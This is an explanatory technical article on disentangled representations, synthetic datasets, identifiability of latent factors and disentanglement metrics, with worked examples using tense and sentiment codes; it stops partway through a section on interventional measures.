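# Disentangled representations and synthetic datasets as tools for controlling semantic content in neural networks

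## What it means to control one semantic feature of a network

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. The constants in that arithmetic, called weights, come from training on examples. The steps are grouped into layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands long, which is the network's representation of the input at that layer. Disentangled representations and synthetic datasets are both tools for changing one meaningful property encoded in a representation while leaving the others unchanged.

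Controlling one feature is hard because a representation encodes many properties at once and nothing in it marks where each one is encoded. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences that vary in voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and scientific, while "Unsuccessfully, the malevolent dragon damaged the corrupted land" is active, past, negative and fantastical.

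Each property that can vary is a factor, and it need not correspond to a single word. Putting the scientist sentence in the past tense changes a verb ending, but making its tone negative means replacing both adjectives and probably the verb, and making it passive reorders the whole sentence. A feature is whatever represents a factor inside the network. It may be a single number in the list, a direction (a way of raising some numbers and lowering others in fixed proportion), or a small group of directions.

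### A case with two factors

Suppose a network stores only tense and sentiment, and has two numbers to do it with. Write $t=+1$ for present and $t=-1$ for past, $s=+1$ for positive and $s=-1$ for negative, and let the representation be $h=(t+s,\ t-s)$. The four kinds of sentence then have these codes:

| Sentence | $t$ | $s$ | $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| present, positive | +1 | +1 | (2, 0) |
| present, negative | +1 | −1 | (0, 2) |
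| past, positive | −1 | +1 | (0, −2) |
| past, negative | −1 | −1 | (−2, 0) |

The code loses nothing. Half the sum of the two numbers gives $t$, and half of the first minus the second gives $s$.

Adding 2 to both numbers moves a past, negative sentence into the present. It raises $t$ by 2 and leaves $s$ unchanged, so the sentence goes from (−2, 0) to (0, 2), which is present and still negative. The first number increases with $t$, but adding 2 to it alone raises both $t$ and $s$ by 1. The sentence then lands on (0, 0), which is halfway from past to present, halfway from negative to positive, and not the code of any sentence. The information in $h$ is the same for both edits, which differ only in direction.

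If the network had stored $(t, s)$ directly, there would have been no choice to get wrong. A representation is disentangled when each factor has its own feature and each feature carries one factor. The code $h$ is a slightly awkward case because it separates tense and sentiment along its diagonals, but each of its two numbers mixes them. We can therefore get control either by training a network whose individual numbers line up with the factors or by finding the diagonals in an existing network.

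### Encoders, decoders and codes

An encoder is a network, or part of one, that maps an input to a representation. A decoder maps a representation back to an input. An autoencoder joins the two and is trained to reconstruct the input from a code much smaller than the input. Each coordinate of that code is a latent variable. An autoencoder could be used to control a feature of a sentence by encoding the sentence, changing one latent variable, and decoding the result. But this training does not favor the code $(t, s)$ over $(t+s,\ t-s)$, because a decoder can learn to reconstruct the input from either.

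Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, added two things to this design, noise and a prior. For an input $x$, the encoder of their variational autoencoder gives each latent variable a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ in place of one exact value. The decoder then receives $z=\mu+\sigma\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is random noise drawn afresh each time from a standard bell curve. The prior $p(z)$ is a fixed distribution that says what codes should look like before any input has arrived, and in their main example it is a standard bell curve in every coordinate, each independent of the rest. Training maximises

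$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - D_{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

where $q(z|x)$ is the encoder's distribution over codes for $x$ and $p(x|z)$ is the decoder's distribution over inputs for a code. The first term rewards accurate rebuilding. The second is a penalty for moving away from the prior, and for one latent variable it comes to $\tfrac12(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\log\sigma^2)$. It is zero when $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=1$ for every input, which is to say when the latent variable carries no information whatever. Information in the code therefore has a price, and training spends it where it improves the rebuilding most.

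Neither term refers to tense or to any other factor. Still, a prior with independent coordinates seemed a natural place to start. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) reported in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the leading methods for learning separate factors without labels were by then largely variants of this model.

A large language model has no such code. Its representations are a by-product of learning to predict the next piece of text. To find a factor in them, researchers have to train another model on them once the network is finished. A probe is a small classifier that predicts one factor from a representation, and it is usually trained on labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained without labels to express the representation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, in the hope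 that each direction corresponds to one recognisable concept.

### Reading, changing and changing alone

People often confuse three claims: that one can read a factor from a representation, that one can change it there, and that one can change it there without changing other factors.

Reading a feature is the weakest of these, and a probe can score very well while partly detecting something else. *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained probes for laughter, emotion and accent on the representations of a speech model. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probes scored above 0.99 between the fourth and eighth layers. But the Welsh recordings all came from one speaker, and so did the New Zealand ones, so for those accents the probe had partly learned to recognise the speaker.

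Steering is an intervention that changes a feature while the network runs in order to change its output. To steer with SAEs, Mueller and colleagues rewrote the representation at a middle layer in terms of an SAE's features and set one feature to a multiple of the largest value it had reached on the training data (five times that value in the main experiment). They then converted the features back into a representation and let the network continue. An SAE never rebuilds a representation exactly, so they also added back the part it had missed. Otherwise, the SAE's errors could have caused some of the change in output.

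A feature that detects a concept well may be a poor one for steering a network's output. Mueller and colleagues cite a finding by Dana Arad and others that the features that detect a concept in the input barely overlap with those that control it in the output. For example, a network can use a feature to detect that a sentence is in the past tense without using that feature when it writes the next sentence.

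Changing a factor alone is the strongest claim, and control requires it. In the two-factor case, adding 2 to the first number raises $t$, so an experimenter who measured only tense would correctly report success on the second claim but miss the unwanted change in sentiment. Mueller and colleagues criticize steering studies for mostly looking at one concept at a time. In their own four-factor test, features that looked well separated when read still changed other factors when steered. Selectivity is how much steering a feature changes its target compared with everything else.

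Whether a feature changes "alone" depends on which factors are tested and where in the network the change is measured. A test with four factors can detect spillover from one into the other three, but not into formality or sentence length. A direction may alter only tense in the representation at one layer, and later layers may then turn that change into a difference of sentiment in the output. This could not happen in the two-factor case because the decoder was exact, but it can happen in a real network.

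### Two proposals

The first proposal is to give each factor its own part of the representation. *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) requires that a factor be recoverable by a simple, preferably linear, transformation that depends on only a few elements of the representation. By that standard $(t, s)$ is better than $h$, because reading tense from $h$ takes both numbers. Locatello and colleagues say the usual intuition is that a change in one factor of the input should change one part of the representation, and they note that no formal definition is widely accepted. Neither version mentions intervening on the representation, so the hope that separation will also give control is a further step, though a common one. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), for instance, seeks separated features both to trace a model's behaviour to particular types of feature and to control those types more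 precisely.

The second proposal is to make data in which the factors vary independently and the maker knows the value of each. Ordinary text rarely meets either condition. *Toward Controlled Generation of Text* (2017) aimed to generate short sentences with a chosen sentiment and tense, but no corpus with tense labels for whole sentences was readily available, so the method had to learn tense from labelled words and phrases. A synthetic dataset avoids this problem because a program, a grammar, a renderer or another model produces the examples to a specification. Mueller and colleagues used a probabilistic grammar, a set of rewriting rules with a probability for each choice, which picks a value for every factor and then picks words that fit. Their factor values allow 48 combinations, and by default the values of each factor are about equally common and the factors are uncorrelated. The grammar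 produced 382,459 training sentences, each with four correct labels. They could also add a correlation, for example by including extra positive sentences about science.

The two-factor case shows why it helps for factors to vary independently. If every present-tense sentence in a corpus is positive and every past-tense one is negative, only two codes occur, (2, 0) and (−2, 0). A probe that takes half of the first number then predicts both tense and sentiment perfectly. The difference between the average present code and the average past code is (4, 0), and adding it to a representation raises both $t$ and $s$ by 2. A contrast pair is two inputs meant to differ in only one factor, such as a past and a present sentence that are both negative. Their codes are (−2, 0) and (0, 2), and adding the difference, (2, 2), changes only tense. Mueller and colleagues point out that two completely correlated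 factors cannot be separated without further assumptions, but that a couple of examples that break the correlation are enough in principle.

Disentangled representations and synthetic datasets support each other. Data with known factors can supply the signal for training a code that keeps features in separate places. In a network that already exists, contrast pairs can locate the features, as (2, 2) did above. Testing needs such data in either case, because nobody can check that sentiment stayed the same without knowing what it was. Disentangled codes can also help produce data. *A Survey of Inductive Biases for Factorial Representation-Learning* (2016), which uses images varying in shape and colour, observes that an invertible code with independent factors can generate examples absent from the original dataset. The weakness of combining the two is that a grammar's sentences are a much narrower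 sample of language than the text language models learn from, as Mueller and colleagues concede about their own sentences.

### Where the idea came from

Researchers were interested in separate factors before the word "disentangled" was in use, and they were asking about brains and learning more than about control. Barlow (1989), in *Unsupervised Learning*, argued that a representation with independent elements lets a learner form associations with logical combinations of elements as well as with single elements. Barlow, Kaushal and Mitchison (1989), in *Finding Minimum Entropy Codes*, looked for such representations by recoding data, including a 7-bit code for keyboard characters, to minimize the sum of the entropies of the individual code elements. (Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain a value is.) If the four kinds of sentence in the table are equally common, each number in $h$ has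 an entropy of 1.5 bits, 3 in total, while $t$ and $s$ have 1 bit each. The sentences contain only 2 bits of information, and the total for $h$ is higher because its two numbers are dependent, since the second must be 0 whenever the first is 2 or −2.

A code without that surplus is factorial, meaning that the probability of a whole pattern is the product of the probabilities of its parts. In *Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization*, Schmidhuber (1992) proposed a way to train a network towards such a code. Each unit has a predictor that learns to predict its value from the other units, and training adjusts the unit to make that prediction fail. Hinton and Zemel then showed that autoencoders could also learn factorial codes. But *Generalized Independent Component Analysis Over Finite Alphabets* (2015) remarks that Barlow gave no direct method for finding such codes, that Schmidhuber's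 scheme appears prone to getting stuck in poor solutions, and that the general problem was still open. Barlow later wrote in *Redundancy reduction revisited* (2001) that he had put too much emphasis on compression.

Around 2012, the emphasis shifted from finding independent features to finding the factors that explain the data. *Disentangling Factors of Variation via Generative Entangling* (2012) proposed learning a representation of face photographs that could be used to recognise either identity or expression, even though identity can swamp expression at the level of pixels. In *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) argued more generally that data arise from explanatory factors, such as the lights, shapes and materials in a scene, which tend to change independently of one another. Until then, the usual approach had been invariance, which makes a representation insensitive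 to whatever is irrelevant to the task. Bengio and colleagues objected that one seldom knows in advance what will be irrelevant, and advised separating as many factors as possible while discarding as little as is practical. This matters for control because a feature such as sentiment can't be adjusted in a representation that has discarded it.

They left open how to turn this goal into something a network can train on. Barlow's criterion does not single out the right code even for two factors. The code $(t,\ ts)$, whose second number is the product of tense and sentiment, also has independent parts and takes 2 bits, but changing its first number while holding the second fixed flips both tense and sentiment. Locatello and colleagues later proved that unlabelled examples cannot rule out such codes without assumptions about both the models and the data.

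## Why unlabelled data do not determine the factors

Take a set of drawings in which the size and the brightness of a shape vary, and suppose both follow a standard bell curve (a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1), independently of each other. Call them $z_1$ and $z_2$. Turning the pair by 45 degrees gives two new numbers:

$$u_1=\frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad u_2=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2}$$

The joint density of $z_1$ and $z_2$ is proportional to $e^{-(z_1^2+z_2^2)/2}$. It depends only on the distance from the origin, which rotation preserves, so $u_1$ and $u_2$ are also independent standard Gaussians.

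For any decoder that draws pictures from $(z_1,z_2)$, there is another that takes $(u_1,u_2)$, rotates it back by 45 degrees and then draws in the same way. Both produce every picture with the same probability, so no score that depends only on those probabilities can distinguish the original pair from the rotated one. The two codes are very different for control, though, because raising $u_1$ by 1 while holding $u_2$ fixed raises size by 0.71 and lowers brightness by 0.71. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) uses such a rotation to explain why an ordinary variational autoencoder is not identifiable. A model is identifiable when the distribution of the data determines its latent variables, apart from harmless changes such as reordering and rescaling.

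### The theorem and its proof

Locatello and colleagues proved that the problem also arises when the factors do not follow a bell curve. Their theorem assumes at least two independent factors with a density $p(z)=\prod_i p(z_i)$. There are then infinitely many invertible functions $f$ for which $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$, but $\partial f_i/\partial z_j\neq 0$ for every $i$ and $j$ at almost every point. Changing any one factor therefore changes every number in the code $f(z)$.

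The proof turns every case into the rotation above:

1. A function $g$ replaces each factor by its percentile, which makes each one uniform between 0 and 1.
2. A function $h$ replaces each percentile by the value a standard Gaussian has at that percentile.
3. An orthogonal matrix $A$ (a rotation or reflection) with no zero entries mixes these Gaussian values, which remain independent standard Gaussians.
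4. The inverses of $h$ and $g$ take the result back to the original scale.

The function is $f=g^{-1}\circ h^{-1}\circ A\circ h\circ g$. Only $A$ mixes the factors, and all its entries are non-zero, so all the partial derivatives of $f$ are non-zero too. Infinitely many matrices have this property, so there are infinitely many such codes.

Suppose size and brightness are uniform between 0 and 1, and let $A$ be the 45-degree rotation. A shape at (0.5, 0.5) has the Gaussian values (0, 0), which the rotation does not change, so its new code is also (0.5, 0.5). A shape at (0.84, 0.5) has the Gaussian values (1, 0). The rotation takes these to (0.71, 0.71), so the new code is (0.76, 0.76). The two shapes differ only in size, but both numbers in the code changed.

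A method given only pictures must give the same answer whether $z$ or $f(z)$ produced them, and a code that separates one set of factors entangles the other. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, stress that this result holds even with infinite data, where some methods that learn from labels are certain to converge on the right answer.

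The theorem does not cover dependent factors, although the paper that proves it predicts a similar result for them. It also does not cover two-valued factors such as tense, because they have no density, but the code $(t,\ ts)$ shows that unlabelled data can fail to determine these factors too.

### Linear and nonlinear mixtures

The code $(t+s,\ t-s)$ for tense and sentiment is also a 45-degree rotation, apart from scale and order, but its two numbers are dependent because $t$ and $s$ are not Gaussian. Requiring independence therefore rules this code out. For example, two independent factors that are uniform between −1 and 1 fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, and a point at its right-hand tip must have a second coordinate of 0, so the two coordinates are dependent. Among independent factors, only Gaussian ones can have a joint distribution that looks the same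 from every angle.

Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this fact. It assumes that the observed signals are mixtures of independent, non-Gaussian sources. If the mixing is linear, the signals can be transformed so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The transformed signals then differ from the sources only by an unknown rotation or reflection, which the independence requirement determines up to the order and sign of the sources.

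This fails when the mixing can be any invertible nonlinear function. The function $f$ from the proof maps the square to itself and entangles the factors, but its outputs are still independent. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that independence does not in general identify the sources of a nonlinear mixture. Locatello and colleagues describe their theorem as related to that result, and say its main novelty is that it explicitly constructs codes that are completely entangled with the true factors.

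### How far built-in preferences help

The theorem rules out only a guarantee of success. Locatello and colleagues note that real data have structure and that a learning method may favour some solutions over others. Such preferences are called inductive biases.

The variational autoencoder has a bias that can favour one code over a rotated version of it, because its usual encoder adds independent noise to each latent variable. Suppose a picture fixes size precisely and brightness only roughly. In the code $(z_1,z_2)$, the uncertainty is an ellipse lined up with the axes, which this encoder can represent. In the rotated code the ellipse is tilted, and the encoder can only approximate it. The training objective can therefore be higher for the original code, even though the two decoders give the same distribution of pictures. This helps only if the uncertainty lines up with the factors someone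 wants to control, so it requires a suitable structure in the data as well as a suitable bias in the model.

In practice, such biases have been unreliable. When Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 image models, the choice of objective explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Objective and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. Some runs did separate the factors well, but the researchers found no way to identify them without labels. This seriously limits the reply, because someone who wants to change only brightness has to know which run to use.

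Sparse autoencoders trained on a language model's activations have a similar problem. Without further assumptions, nothing guarantees that they recover the underlying concepts, and methods without such a guarantee can give different solutions in different training runs (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025, *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*).

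### Adding information about the factors

Labels are the most direct remedy. If we knew that a code differed from the true factors only by a rotation in the plane, one picture with known size and brightness would be enough to find the angle, unless it lay at the origin. A general nonlinear $f$ has far more freedom, so a limited set of labels must be combined with an assumption about how the code behaves between the labelled examples. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* distinguishes full labels for a few observations from weaker labels that usually cover the whole dataset.

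A weaker kind of information is an auxiliary variable observed along with each input, such as the time of a recording or the class of an object. Khemakhem and colleagues assume that the factors are independent once this variable is known, and that their distributions change with it. If brightness varies three times as much as size in one class of drawings, a code could shrink brightness until the cloud of points is round, and then rotate the cloud undetected. But the same shrinking leaves the cloud oblong in a class where the ratio of the two spreads is different, and rotating an oblong cloud makes its coordinates dependent, which violates the assumption.

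For nonlinear decoders their theorem needs more than this:

- The decoder never maps two codes to the same noise-free output.
- Each factor's distribution, given the auxiliary variable, belongs to the exponential family, a broad class that includes the Gaussian.
- If there are $n$ factors and $k$ quantities describe how each one's distribution changes, the auxiliary variable takes at least $nk+1$ values, and the changes across those values are sufficiently varied.

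So two Gaussian factors whose means and variances both change need five classes. If only their means change, no number of classes is enough, because every class is the same round cloud in a different place and all the clouds can rotate together.

Khemakhem and colleagues tested the method on artificial data in which a neural network mixed five factors. The data had 40 segments of 1,000 samples each, and the segment number was the auxiliary variable. The average correlation between the true factors and their matched latent variables was above 0.95, while an ordinary variational autoencoder and two variants designed for disentanglement failed to recover the factors well. The method's theoretical guarantee assumes training conditions that are far from practice. *I Don't Need u* (2021) lists them as infinite data, an infinitely flexible model, an encoder family that contains the true distribution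 over codes, and an optimiser that finds the global maximum. Khemakhem and colleagues also withdrew their claim that the proof covers discrete observations, such as text, although their experiments suggested that recovery is possible there too.

### Pairs, interventions and sparse changes

Pairs of inputs can also break the symmetry. In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) consider two pictures that share a random subset of their factors, with newly sampled values for the other $k$. The pairs are not labelled with the factors that changed. If each pair of drawings differs only in size or only in brightness, exactly one number changes in the code $(z_1,z_2)$, but both change in the rotated code. A model that must explain each pair by changing one number therefore cannot use the rotated code.

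Their theorem assumes continuous, independent factors, a smooth and invertible decoder, unlimited pairs and a known, fixed $k$. It also requires that, for every factor, two randomly drawn pairs can have that factor as the only one shared in both. Any model of this form that matches the distribution of pairs then recovers the factors, up to their order and a separate, possibly nonlinear rescaling of each. In practice the method estimates $k$ for each pair, and *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) notes that $k$ may differ between pairs.

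On five image datasets, models trained on such pairs separated the factors better than models trained on single pictures. Locatello and colleagues could also choose among the pair-trained models without labels, by comparing their reconstruction loss. Selection without labels had failed for models trained on single pictures. However, methods that were given one changed factor and assumed it was the only one did worse when other factors had also changed.

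Resampling some factors while holding the rest fixed is an intervention, which can be informative even without matched pairs. If someone sets size to 0 in every drawing, the points $(z_1,z_2)$ fall on the brightness axis, but in the rotated code they fall on a diagonal along which both numbers vary. This works only if the intervention does not also change brightness. Two video frames of a robot arm, an example Locatello and colleagues use, may differ in lighting as well as in the position of a joint.

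Another option is to restrict the decoder, for instance to linear functions, but this is not enough alone because rotating two Gaussians is a linear operation. Joshi and colleagues combine a linear restriction with sparse changes. They assume that a language model's representation is a linear function of the underlying concepts, so the difference between two representations is a linear function of the changes in those concepts. The concepts that vary within pairs must have linearly independent directions in the representation, and the observed changes must span all of them. Without sparsity, these assumptions identify the changes only up to an invertible linear mixture, which could still be $(t+s,\ t-s)$.

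Sparsity removes the mixture by requiring a code that represents each pair with as few changes as possible. Suppose tense $t$ and sentiment $s$ are continuous scales, and half the pairs change only $t$ while the other half change only $s$. The code $(t,s)$ then needs one non-zero change per pair, and $(t+s,\ t-s)$ needs two. The proof requires that each concept stays fixed in some pairs, and that every other concept changes in at least one of those pairs. A single pair may still change all but one of the concepts.

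The proof also assumes that the sizes of the changes vary continuously. Without this assumption, the sparsest code can be wrong. Let $t$ and $s$ be two-valued again, and suppose 10% of pairs change only tense, 10% only sentiment and 80% both. When both change, each moves up or down by 2, so either $t+s$ or $t-s$ stays the same. The correct code then averages 1.8 changes per pair, and the mixed code only 1.2. If the sizes varied continuously, the changes would almost never cancel like this.

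Whether language models meet the linear assumption has to be tested empirically. Mueller and colleagues found that a linear probe for any one value of their four factors was accurate on that value and at chance on the other factors. This is evidence that those four factors can be read linearly, but it does not show that the whole representation is a linear function of the concepts behind a text.

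### What synthetic data can supply

The maker of a synthetic dataset can provide much of this information by design. The labels come with the data. A grammar or renderer can also give different classes different spreads, which makes the class a suitable auxiliary variable. It can regenerate an example with one factor changed and everything else fixed, which provides both an intervention and a pair. Locatello and colleagues made their pairs this way, by resampling known factors in existing image datasets. The maker can also check that every factor sometimes changes without the others, which is hard to verify in found text.

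Joshi and colleagues mention language models as a cheap source of pairs, but these pairs give less control because the model may change tone or length along with the intended concept. Their method tolerates several unknown changes per pair, but the concepts that change must vary enough across pairs. No dataset can make an existing network encode the factors linearly, because the network's earlier training fixed the encoding. A synthetic dataset controls only how the factors vary in the input.

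### Factors that always occur together

The theorem assumes that the factors are independent and that every combination of their values can occur. Complete correlation causes a different problem, which even labels do not solve. In the corpus where all present-tense sentences are positive and all past-tense ones negative, $t=s$ for every sentence. A feature that encodes tense, one that encodes sentiment and one that encodes their average therefore have the same value on every sentence. They differ only on sentences that the data do not contain, such as a negative one in the present tense. The labels for tense and sentiment are identical, and the sentences in any pair differ in both factors or in neither, so the conditions for learning from pairs and from sparse changes both fail.

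A few examples of the missing combinations would resolve the ambiguity, and the maker of a grammar can write some. Mueller and colleagues varied the correlation between positive sentiment and the science domain, and report that autoencoders trained on sparse changes recovered the concepts about equally well up to a correlation of 1.0, as they say the theory predicts. The theorem does not guarantee this for two concepts that never change separately. But they raised the correlation by adding positive science sentences, which does not by itself remove the examples that break the pattern, so some may have remained.

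## How separation and selective control are measured

An identifiability theorem gives conditions under which a method would recover the true factors. To find out how well a trained network has recovered them, researchers compare its features with known factor values, usually on synthetic data. Correlational measures describe how closely each feature follows each factor across a dataset. Interventional measures describe how all the factors change when researchers alter one feature while the network runs.

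### The mean correlation coefficient

Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, reviewed 62 papers on recovering latent factors and found that 25 relied on the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), against nine for the next most common measure. For $d$ factors $z_i$ and a code $\hat z$, it is

$$\mathrm{MCC}=\frac1d\,\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\big|\mathrm{Corr}(z_i,\hat z_{\pi(i)})\big|$$

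where $\pi$ pairs each factor with a different latent variable. In practice, as *ICE-BeeM* (2020) explains, one computes every pairwise correlation and picks the pairing with the highest average. The score runs from 0 to 1 without further normalisation, and a code that only reorders and rescales the factors gets 1. Mueller and colleagues use a looser version. They pick the most correlated feature for each factor value on training data, so two values may share a feature, and then average the correlations on separate test sentences.

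A code can get a middling MCC without separating the factors at all. For example, the code $(t+s,\ t-s)$ mixes tense $t$ and sentiment $s$ equally in both of its numbers. Each number has an absolute correlation of $1/\sqrt2$ with each factor, so the code's MCC is about 0.71.

MCC can also be too low. *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues, 2023) points out that correlation, unlike mutual information, does not account for arbitrary nonlinear dependence. If a factor $z$ follows a standard bell curve and a latent variable stores $z^3$, the variable encodes only that factor, but their correlation is 0.77. Correlating ranks instead of raw values fixes this case, but not cases where a code spreads a factor over several numbers, such as an angle stored as its sine and cosine. Joshi and colleagues built such codes, and MCC fell from about 0.85 with two numbers per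 factor to about 0.65 with ten, although every factor remained recoverable.

Correlated factors distort the score as well. Suppose tense and sentiment are continuous scales with equal variance and correlation $\rho$, and the code is $(t+0.5s,\ s+0.5t)$. The formula that Joshi and colleagues derive for mixtures of this kind gives

$$\mathrm{MCC}=\frac{1+0.5\rho}{\sqrt{1.25+\rho}}$$

This value rises from 0.89 when $\rho=0$ to 0.99 when $\rho=0.9$, although the code does not change. For other mixtures it can fall, as with $(t+s,\ t-s)$, where it drops from 0.71 to 0.60. Mueller and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring on test sentences in which the factors are uncorrelated.

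Finally, choosing the best match among many latent variables can raise the MCC by chance. For a random code with $m$ latent variables and $n$ examples, Joshi and colleagues derive an expected score of at least roughly $\sqrt{2\ln m/n}$. In one of their simulations, with half as many latent variables as examples, pure noise scored 0.83, well above the 0.48 that the formula gives. They advise against trusting MCC when $m/n$ exceeds 0.1. That ratio is a crude guide, since their formula gives a minimum of 0.21 for 10 latent variables and 100 examples but 0.02 for 4,096 and 40,960. They also recommend scoring a random code of the same size, which is a more direct check.

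### The mutual information gap

The mutual information $I(v;z)$ is the amount by which knowing $v$ reduces the uncertainty (entropy) of $z$. The mutual information gap (MIG) compares the two latent variables that tell most about each factor:

$$\mathrm{MIG}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{H(z_k)}\Big(I(v_{j_k};z_k)-\max_{j\ne j_k}I(v_j;z_k)\Big)$$

Here $K$ is the number of factors, $H(z_k)$ is the entropy of factor $k$, and $v_{j_k}$ is the latent variable with the most information about that factor. Dividing by the entropy keeps the score between 0 and 1. The logarithm base does not affect the score, provided it is the same for the entropy and the mutual information.

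In the code $(t+s,\ t-s)$, the first number determines the tense when it is 2 or −2 and gives no information about it when it is 0. Each case occurs half the time, so the first number carries 0.5 bits about tense. The second number also carries 0.5 bits, so the gap is 0. The code $(t,s)$ gets the full score of 1.

MIG measures compactness, which is whether a factor sits in a single latent variable, but not modularity, which is whether that variable is free of other factors. For example, a latent variable equal to $2t+s$ takes four values, each of which determines both tense and sentiment. If the rest of the code is noise, MIG is 1, but changing tense alone by a fixed amount through that variable would require knowing how it combines the two factors. Hsu and colleagues add that the gap depends only on the two largest entries. To measure modularity, they take each latent variable's largest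 normalised mutual information, divide it by the sum over all factors, average over the latent variables, and rescale the result to between 0 and 1.

### Disentanglement, completeness, informativeness and explicitness

Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, start from a probe that predicts $K$ factors from a code of $L$ numbers. The importance $R_{ij}\ge0$ is the contribution of number $i$ to predicting factor $j$, scaled so that the importances for each factor add up to 1. Dividing a feature's importances by their total gives its shares, $P_{ij}=R_{ij}/\sum_k R_{ik}$. Its disentanglement is

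$$D_i=1+\sum_{j=1}^{K}P_{ij}\log_K P_{ij}$$

and the overall score $D$ averages these with weights $\frac1K\sum_j R_{ij}$, so that features the probe hardly uses count for little.

For example, a feature's importances for four factors might be 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0, which already add up to 1. With logarithms to base 4 (and $0\log0$ counted as 0), the sum is $0.9\log_4 0.9+0.1\log_4 0.1\approx-0.23$, so $D_i\approx1-0.23=0.77$. An even split of 0.25 each gives a sum of −1 and a score of 0. The base has to equal the number of factors for an even split to score 0. With natural logarithms, it would score −0.39.

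Completeness applies the same idea to factors, with the size of the code as the base:

$$C_j=1+\sum_{i=1}^{L}R_{ij}\log_L R_{ij}$$

The overall $C$ is the plain average over factors. It is low when a code splits one factor over many features.

Disentanglement and completeness scores are hard to compare across experiments because their entropy logarithms use the number of factors and the number of features, respectively, as bases. A feature divided equally between tense and sentiment has a disentanglement of 0 if those are the only factors, and 0.5 if there are four. A factor spread equally over ten features has a completeness of 0 if the code has only those ten features, and 0.75 if it has 10,000.

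Informativeness is $I_j=1-\mathbb{E}[\ell(z_j,f_j(c))]$, one minus the average loss $\ell$ of a probe $f_j$ that predicts factor $j$ from the code $c$. Explicitness describes how simple that probe can be. Eastwood and colleagues train probes of increasing capacity, from $\kappa_1$ to $\kappa_T$, and plot their losses. If $A_j$ is the area between this curve and the lowest loss that the code allows, then

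$$E_j=1-\frac{A_j}{\tfrac12(\kappa_T-\kappa_1)(\ell_j^{b}-\ell_j^{*})}$$

where $\ell_j^b$ is a baseline loss, such as that of always guessing the average, and $\ell_j^*$ is the best loss possible. Both $I$ and $E$ average over factors, and neither uses a logarithm of its own (though the loss may). Explicitness is 1 when the simplest probe already does as well as any other. That is also true of pure noise, on which no probe does well, so a high $E$ means little without a high $I$. The last letter, $S$, is the size ratio $K/L$. Eastwood and colleagues report it because larger codes tend to score higher on both: on images of a robot arm with seven factors, an autoencoder's explicitness rose from 0.71 with seven latent variables to 0.93 with 500.

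Together, the scores show how a code relates to the factors. If $I=E=1$ and the simplest probe is linear, the code is an invertible linear mixture of the factors. If $D=C=I=1$ and the code has as many numbers as there are factors, each number is a rescaling, possibly nonlinear, of one factor. The second result requires an importance measure that is zero only for features the probe does not use, and some common measures lack this property.

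### Where the correlational scores disagree

Four small codes for tense and sentiment, two independent factors with two values each, show how much the scores can differ. The scores assume a probe that can compute any function of the code and that gives equal importance to equally useful numbers in it.

| Code | MCC | MIG | $D$ | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(t,\ s)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $(t+s,\ t-s)$ | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
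| $(t,\ t,\ s)$ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.68 |
| $(2t+s,\ \text{noise})$ | 0.45 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The duplicated code barely hinders control, since one can change both copies of tense together. The packed code is much worse for control, yet it gets the maximum score on MIG and completeness. *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020) likewise treats compactness as less important than modularity in many applications.

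Measures of disentanglement also disagree on trained networks. In *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) trained more than 14,000 image models on eight datasets and found that the measures did not always agree on what counts as disentangled. Several of the scores first estimate a table that relates factors to latent variables, then reduce the table to one number. The researchers recombined these steps, for example by applying the disentanglement formula to a table of mutual information, and traced the differences to both the definitions and the way the table is estimated. Two papers may therefore report different "disentanglement" scores even when they use the same formula. For MIG, Locatello and colleagues sorted values into 20 bins, and Hsu and colleagues show that estimates of mutual information are very sensitive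 to the choice of bins.

$D$ can also be high for a poor code. In simulations by Joshi and colleagues, it stayed at 1 when a code dropped nine of ten independent factors, because absent factors carry no weight in the average. MCC also stayed at 1, since their version averages only over matched pairs. Informativeness does fall in this case. For linearly mixed codes, $D$ rose from about 0.42 to about 0.80 as the code grew from 1.5 to 10 numbers per factor, although separation did not improve. This calls for caution with sparse autoencoders, whose dictionaries are far larger than any list of labelled factors. However, Joshi and colleagues constructed their codes by hand, and their analysis does not cover discrete factors such as tense.

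### Selectivity, independence and disjointness

Some older scores for image models also involve interventions, but they change the input. One, which Locatello and colleagues call the BetaVAE metric, holds a single factor fixed across two batches of pictures and trains a linear classifier to identify that factor from the differences between their codes. This tests how the code responds to the factors, but control depends on how changing the code affects the factors.

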